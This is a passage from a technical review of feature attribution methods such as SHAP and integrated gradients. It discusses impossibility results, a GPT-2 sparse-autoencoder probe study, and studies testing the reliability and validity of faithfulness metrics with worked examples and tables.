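- The method is linear. If one model is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain models that behave differently near the input but have the same output there and the same reference output. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

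SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions. Under the theorem's conditions, no rule for reading their attributions can guarantee rates that add up to more than 1 for every model in the class.

Two models that use a single feature are enough to show why. The feature takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and the patient's value is 3:

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
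| Output of model A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Output of model B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models return 0.8 for this patient, and both have an average output of 0.5. SHAP assigns zero to features that a model doesn't use, so by completeness the one feature both models use must get 0.3 in each. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 1 gives it 0.6 in each. Yet raising the feature from 3 to 4 raises model A's output by 0.1 and lowers model B's by 0.5.

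A user who sees 0.3 and says "rises" with probability q is right about model A with probability q and about model B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would with random guessing. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function, so A can be swapped for B inside the larger model without changing any attribution.

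### Experiments and direct queries

The theorem is about guarantees, so it leaves open how attributions perform on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this on eight datasets using ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly instead. A user who wants to know whether the output rises with albumin can change albumin, run the model and check the output. If the question covers many possible changes, the user samples them at random. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the relevant behaviour is. If the output rises for 1 percent of the changes, 300 random queries have a 5 percent chance of missing all of them. Their paper describes a case that takes about 20,000 evaluations.

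This is a strong argument against using SHAP to answer a question that someone can already state precisely. Attributions may still help a user choose which of a thousand features to query first. Direct queries, like removal tests, may describe a patient who couldn't exist. They also show only what happens when someone edits the model's input. As with the clerk who typed in the wrong age, the answer can be correct about the model but wrong about a patient who really changes.

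### Disputes over the theorem's reach

The theorem covers models as awkward as model B, which training might rarely produce. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) therefore interpret it as showing what happens when the assumptions are too general.

One of their own theorems helps show where attributions do work. It covers any method that is complete and linear, gives unused features zero attribution and doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. For a smooth model, the method's attributions equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder whose upper limit grows with the model's curvature. If the model is almost linear and the user knows the baseline, the attribution therefore shows whether the output rises with the feature.

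Taimeskhanov and Garreau think completeness is too restrictive and propose methods that keep only linearity. For a model with two features, one of these methods defines each feature's attribution as the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. This method wouldn't help with models A and B. The attribution would be 0.8 for both, because each model returns 0.8 at the patient's value whatever values the other features take.

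*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general criterion. It starts with the models a user considers possible, keeps those that give the known output for one input, and then keeps only those that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step limits the combinations of predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

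By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size and informative for shallow ones. For example, if a tree has a single split and haemoglobin is the only feature with a non-zero SHAP value for a patient, the tree must split on haemoglobin, so any two patients with the same haemoglobin get the same prediction. A large tree could make almost any prediction for other patients and still produce the same SHAP values for this one.

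Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients, which the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover because gradients aren't complete. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the user knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small. This limits the scope of the impossibility result. Users could also ask for a bound on how sharply a model's output can change, which would make its attributions more useful.

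*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the impossibility theorem relies on complex functions with many linear pieces. Its own theorem shows that attributions with one number per feature fail even for very simple functions. A product illustrates the difficulty. If a model multiplies two features that both equal 1, setting either to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. No two scores can match the individual effects and also add up to the joint effect. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends scoring groups of features instead. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not suggesting a way forward, but this overlooks the direct queries they suggested.

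Attributions for many inputs can support a conclusion that one attribution can't. However, a feature is not necessarily dispensable when its average absolute SHAP value over real data is close to zero, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed a model whose output clearly depends on its first feature, although that feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible data point. The values are zero because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, and they chose the outputs there to cancel the feature's effect.

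They propose shuffling each column of the dataset separately before computing the SHAP values, and they prove that a feature can safely be removed if its average on the shuffled data is small. A large average does not guarantee that the feature matters on real data, because it may reflect how the model treats combinations of values that never occur. A user could therefore keep a feature that makes no difference in practice.

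### Edited sentences and a language model's internal features

Attribution methods can also score quantities inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, most of them inactive at a time. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use these features to tell positive from negative movie reviews, and computed SHAP values for the probes.

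One test edits sentences to create cases with a known source of change. Each edit either deletes the only word that expresses a sentiment or adds a clause with a sentiment to a neutral sentence. The edits were checked by comparing the language model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The difference between the two scores moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the insertions.

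They tested whether attributions could pick out the internal features whose activity had changed, measured by AUC, where chance is 0.5. They also switched features off one at a time and correlated the effects on the language model with the attributions:

| Attribution | AUC, insertions | AUC, deletions | Correlation with effects, insertions | Correlation with effects, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
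| SHAP for each sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.254 |
| SHAP averaged over sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 | 0.458 | 0.163 |
| Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0.167 | −0.099 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that the attributions describe the edited sentence. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activity and its average activity. Once a deletion has made a feature inactive, its SHAP value is the same as in any other sentence where it is inactive, so the value doesn't show that the feature changed.

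An AUC below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are wrong either. The linear probe gives non-zero weight to only about 1,400 of the 32,768 features. If an edit activates a feature that has zero weight in the probe, the correct attribution is zero, but the test counts that zero as a miss.

In a separate experiment, they slightly increased the activity of each of 116 features and measured the effect on the language model. For a non-linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

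For the linear probe, the SHAP values had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects, while the probe's weights had one of 0.41. This gap is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the averaged SHAP value is a weight times the difference between a feature's average activity in two samples of reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. The experiment measured rates of change, which is what the weights are.

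The study also computes SHAP values for a linear probe but tests them against the language model, GPT-2. These values are exact for a linear probe, so any disagreement must come from differences between the probe and GPT-2 or between what SHAP and the test measure. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether the features matter to the language model. The study is therefore useful to someone who wants to explain GPT-2 through a probe, but it is a poor test of whether SHAP correctly explains the model it is given.

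## Agreement of faithfulness scores with each other and with known answers

Faithfulness scores themselves need testing. Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Many studies of faithfulness scores have started with reliability because researchers can check it without knowing any correct attribution.

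### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated each image as an examiner who ranks the same attribution methods. They measured how well the examiners agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The experiment used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86 percent accuracy. Four attribution methods were ranked on each of the 10,000 test images using three faithfulness scores. Two of the scores were versions of AOPC after removing 100 pixels, and the third was the correlation between the attributions and the effects of changing single pixels. Alpha measures how well the rankings agree across images. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

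| Score | α, pixels set to the average colour | α, pixels set to random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often consider an alpha below 0.65 unreliable. With only two methods to rank, alpha equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the more successful method wins. An alpha of 0.65 means that this method wins on 90 percent of images, 0.37 means 80 percent, and 0.04 means 60 percent. With four methods, the conversion is only a rough guide.

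A low alpha does little to weaken claims about averages, because a method that scores best on 60 percent of 10,000 images is clearly ahead overall. It matters much more to a doctor who wants to know whether LIME or SHAP gives the better attribution for a particular patient. A low alpha also doesn't prove that the score is flawed, since different methods may really be better for different images.

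Tomsett and colleagues also compared the scores with each other. By the paper's formula, a high AOPC is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are removed first. For SHAP, these two versions of AOPC had a rank correlation of 0.77 across images, so the images on which SHAP looked best by one version tended to be those on which it looked worst by the other. A likely reason is that some images lose their class score quickly whichever pixels are removed, so both versions partly measure how fragile the image is.

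Comparing each attribution with alternatives for the same image should reduce this effect. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes such a comparison, the Quality Gap Estimate, which generalises the usual comparison with a random attribution. The estimate can't remove an advantage that a score gives one method for the wrong reasons.

The average rankings also conflicted. Gradient × input or SHAP scored best when the most important pixels were removed first, depending on the replacement colour. An edge detector, which does not use the network, scored best when the least important pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour destroys little information.

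The network was more than 99 percent confident on 59 percent of the images. SHAP and gradient × input mark some pixels as evidence against the class, and the test removes these first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but it can hardly rise on those images. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80 percent, both methods did better than a random order, as they should.

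### High reliability without validity

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same psychometric checks to scores that don't involve removal. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from a target class, and checked whether the attribution for that class fell on those two. This assumes that the evidence for a class lies in photographs of that class, and it doesn't measure whether an attribution highlights the right part of a photograph. As they point out, a method that highlighted a single pixel could get a perfect score.

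One of their scores, precision, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target photographs. They used it to rank eight attribution methods:

| Photographs | α, ResNet-50 | α, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

These values are mostly higher than those for removal scores, but the two sets can't be compared directly because the networks, images and methods differ. The low values for the dogs are reasonable, since the networks can hardly distinguish the breeds and the answer key makes little sense there.

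Another of their scores, sensitivity, had an alpha of 0.98 on the same dogs with ResNet-50. This ranking covered only the four methods that can give negative attributions:

sensitivity = positive attribution on target photographs / (positive + negative attribution on target photographs)

Both quantities are absolute values. A method that never gives negative attributions therefore scores 1, even if most of its attribution falls on the wrong photographs. Fresz and colleagues found that one of the four methods gave almost no negative importance. The ranking was probably so consistent because it reflected each method's tendency to give positive or negative values. Fresz and colleagues count the higher reliability of such scores as an advantage, but on the dogs the scores seem to be consistent without being accurate.

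*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) extended these checks to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its output. It tested eight scores on wine data and handwritten digits. Most of the scores ranked the methods consistently across samples, but agreement between methods was low.

### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that nobody can check whether a score is valid when the correct attributions are unknown. Their framework, MetaQuantus, tests a score's reliability in two ways. After a tiny change to the input or the network's weights that doesn't alter the predicted class, the score should stay about the same and rank the attribution methods in the same order. After a change large enough to alter the predicted class, the score should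 get clearly worse. MetaQuantus averages four such measurements into a number between 0 and 1.

| Test | MetaQuantus result on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 |
| Parameter-randomisation test | 0.697 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 |
| Mass accuracy, using outlines of the objects | 0.580 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 |

In an experiment that ranked three attribution methods by faithfulness correlation, a method kept its rank after a tiny disturbance only 33 to 34 percent of the time, about as often as with ranks assigned at random. When the ranking used pixel flipping, a method kept its rank about 71 percent of the time.

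Some of the other measurements are harder to interpret. To check whether a tiny disturbance changes a score, Hedström and colleagues run a significance test and average the p-values, treating 1 as ideal. But if the disturbance has only random effects, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Most of the scores had averages of about 0.5, which may be the best possible result even for a score that works properly.

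The requirement that scores get worse after a large disturbance can also penalise a valid score. For example, the gradient of a linear model has an infidelity of zero both before and after a tester scrambles the weights. Both scores are correct, but MetaQuantus would penalise infidelity for not getting worse.

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable score isn't necessarily valid. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that measuring a requirement reliably doesn't show that the requirement is the right one.

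*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, to replace the many separate tests. It measures how well an explanation aligns with the model, accounting for the non-linear way the model transforms its inputs. It needs no threshold and works for text, images and tables. A single score would leave researchers less room to choose convenient settings. But its standard of correctness is still the model's behaviour under disturbance, so it needs validating against known answers, as the older scores do.

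### Informed attributions against random ones

A simple test of validity is to give a score two attributions, one better than the other, and see which it ranks higher. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call the success rate diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(the score ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

To get such pairs without knowing the correct attributions, they assumed that an attribution from an established method is very likely more faithful than random numbers. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. In each pair, u came from LIME, occlusion, the gradient or integrated gradients, and v was random. The table gives averages over three text datasets for BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN).

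| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average number of model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation with confidence as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with effects of single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

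The last score looks worse than it is because it can only be 0 or 1, most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. Even so, comprehensiveness failed to favour the informed attribution in about one pair in four.

In this test, "correct" means only that the attribution was computed from the model. Chan and colleagues prove that if the assumption about a pair is wrong with probability at most ε, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε. But they don't measure ε, which would require the kind of trustworthy faithfulness test they are looking for. The assumption isn't always safe, since Hooker and colleagues found that integrated gradients did worse than random pixels on ROAR.

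### Why beating random attributions is not enough

Suppose a score equals an attribution's true quality plus noise. Random attributions have a quality of 0, method A has 1 and method B has 1.1. Let the noise be large enough that A beats random attributions 76 percent of the time, roughly the rate for comprehensiveness. The score then ranks B above A for only 53 percent of inputs. When averaged over 1,000 inputs, the score ranks B above A with a probability of 99 percent.

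Averaging doesn't help if the score also adds 0.2 to A's result for something unrelated to quality, such as the smoothness of its maps. With this bonus, A beats random attributions 80 percent of the time, so the score's diagnosticity has gone up. But the average over 1,000 inputs wrongly ranks A above B with a probability of 99 percent, and using more inputs would make this error even more likely.

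*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in which a word's attribution determines how much of it the test keeps or removes. The change raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462, but the two scores still disagreed about which attribution methods were best. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) later pointed out that methods with larger average attributions may keep more words and get inflated scores as a result, a problem the diagnosticity results had not revealed. It proposed comparing methods only when they are expected to keep the same number of words.

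A stronger test would use pairs of explanations in which the better one is known for certain. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) comes closer to this by editing language models. In one of its examples, a model answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher because it has learned that she is a singer, so a faithful explanation has to mention singing. Testers who edit what a model has learned about a person have good reason to expect one particular explanation to be faithful and another not to be. The correct answers are then based on the model's reasons, which is closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness than beating random numbers is. But this test is for explanations written in words, so its results may not carry over to lists of attributions.

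### Agreement with computed Shapley values

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, made it possible to compare faithfulness scores directly with a computed answer. Their software, XAI-Bench, generates features from a known distribution, such as a multivariate normal, so a tester can calculate the model's expected output for any set of known features and use it to compute conditional Shapley values. An attribution method's reference score is the correlation between its attributions and these values.

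They reported this reference score and four others for up to seven methods, including random attributions. The others were ROAR, infidelity, a single-feature faithfulness correlation, and monotonicity, which checks whether features have steadily larger effects as they are added in order. The table shows correlations calculated from the paper's averages, with infidelity reversed so that higher is better. A correlation of 1 means that a score ranked the methods in the same order as the reference score.

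| Score | Artificial non-linear data, neural network | Simulated wine data, decision tree | Simulated forest fires, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature correlation | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Infidelity | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Monotonicity | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

No score agreed closely with the reference in all three cases. ROAR agreed almost perfectly with it on the artificial data, but on the wine data ROAR ranked the reference's best method last. With only six or seven methods, even a correlation of 0.77 could easily be due to chance.

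The single-feature correlation did best overall, partly because it separated the useful methods from those that were no better than random. However, it seriously misranked two methods, MAPLE and breakDown, on the forest fires data. MAPLE had a correlation of 0.80 with the Shapley values but a faithfulness score of only 0.08, while breakDown had a correlation of 0.11 and a higher faithfulness score of 0.16.

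On the artificial data, breakDown had the best monotonicity and the worst agreement with the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown greedily picks the features with the greatest effect on the output, which suits a test that adds features in order of importance. The differences in monotonicity were also small, with breakDown scoring 0.562 and random attributions scoring 0.525.

The reference is itself an attribution method, so comparing scores with it isn't strictly a test of correctness. SHAPR naturally came first because it estimates conditional Shapley values. The reference also overlaps with the single-feature correlation, so some agreement between them is built in. With D features, each feature comes last in 1/D of the orders that a Shapley value averages over, and its effect in those orders is exactly the change that the single-feature test measures. Even perfect agreement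 with the reference wouldn't show that an attribution is right about the target or about which inputs the model uses, because conditional Shapley values give importance to suppressors and to unused copies of a feature.

### Conditions for agreement and gaps in the evidence

There is one case in which agreement is certain. Suppose a model adds up a separate contribution gⱼ(xⱼ) from each feature. A tester removes one feature at a time, replaces it with values drawn without regard to the others, and averages the results. The output then falls by

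gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ

This is also the feature's marginal Shapley value. If the features are independent, the conditional Shapley value is the same. The single-feature test, occlusion and both kinds of Shapley value then give the same answer, provided the tester uses the original model. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that most attribution methods had faithfulness scores above 0.9 on linear data with independent features.

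The scores generally fell as the features became more correlated. LIME's fell by as much as 90 percent when the features were almost identical. LIME's attributions may not have gotten worse, because XAI-Bench replaces removed features with values conditioned on the remaining ones. When the features are almost copies of each other, the replacement is nearly the same as the original value, and the remaining effects mostly reflect small differences between the copies. In the earlier example of a model that returns A and ignores its copy B, removing either feature this way has no effect, although each has a conditional Shapley value of 0.25.

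Natural replacement values therefore don't guarantee agreement, even when the tester knows the exact distribution of the data. The tester has to estimate that distribution for real photographs and patient records. Liu and colleagues suggest simulating a dataset with the same correlations as the real one, as they did for the wines.

There is less evidence for images and text. In Zhou and Shah's experiment with planted words, informed methods had higher comprehensiveness than random ones, but the better of two good methods didn't reliably score higher. The mosaics test where an attribution falls, not whether its removal score is accurate. Chan and colleagues suggested using a linear model to provide known answers but left this to future work. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network could provide known answers for images, but they used it to evaluate attribution methods, not faithfulness scores.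 A useful next experiment would be to take several methods that all do well on such a network and check whether comprehensiveness, deletion or infidelity ranks them correctly.
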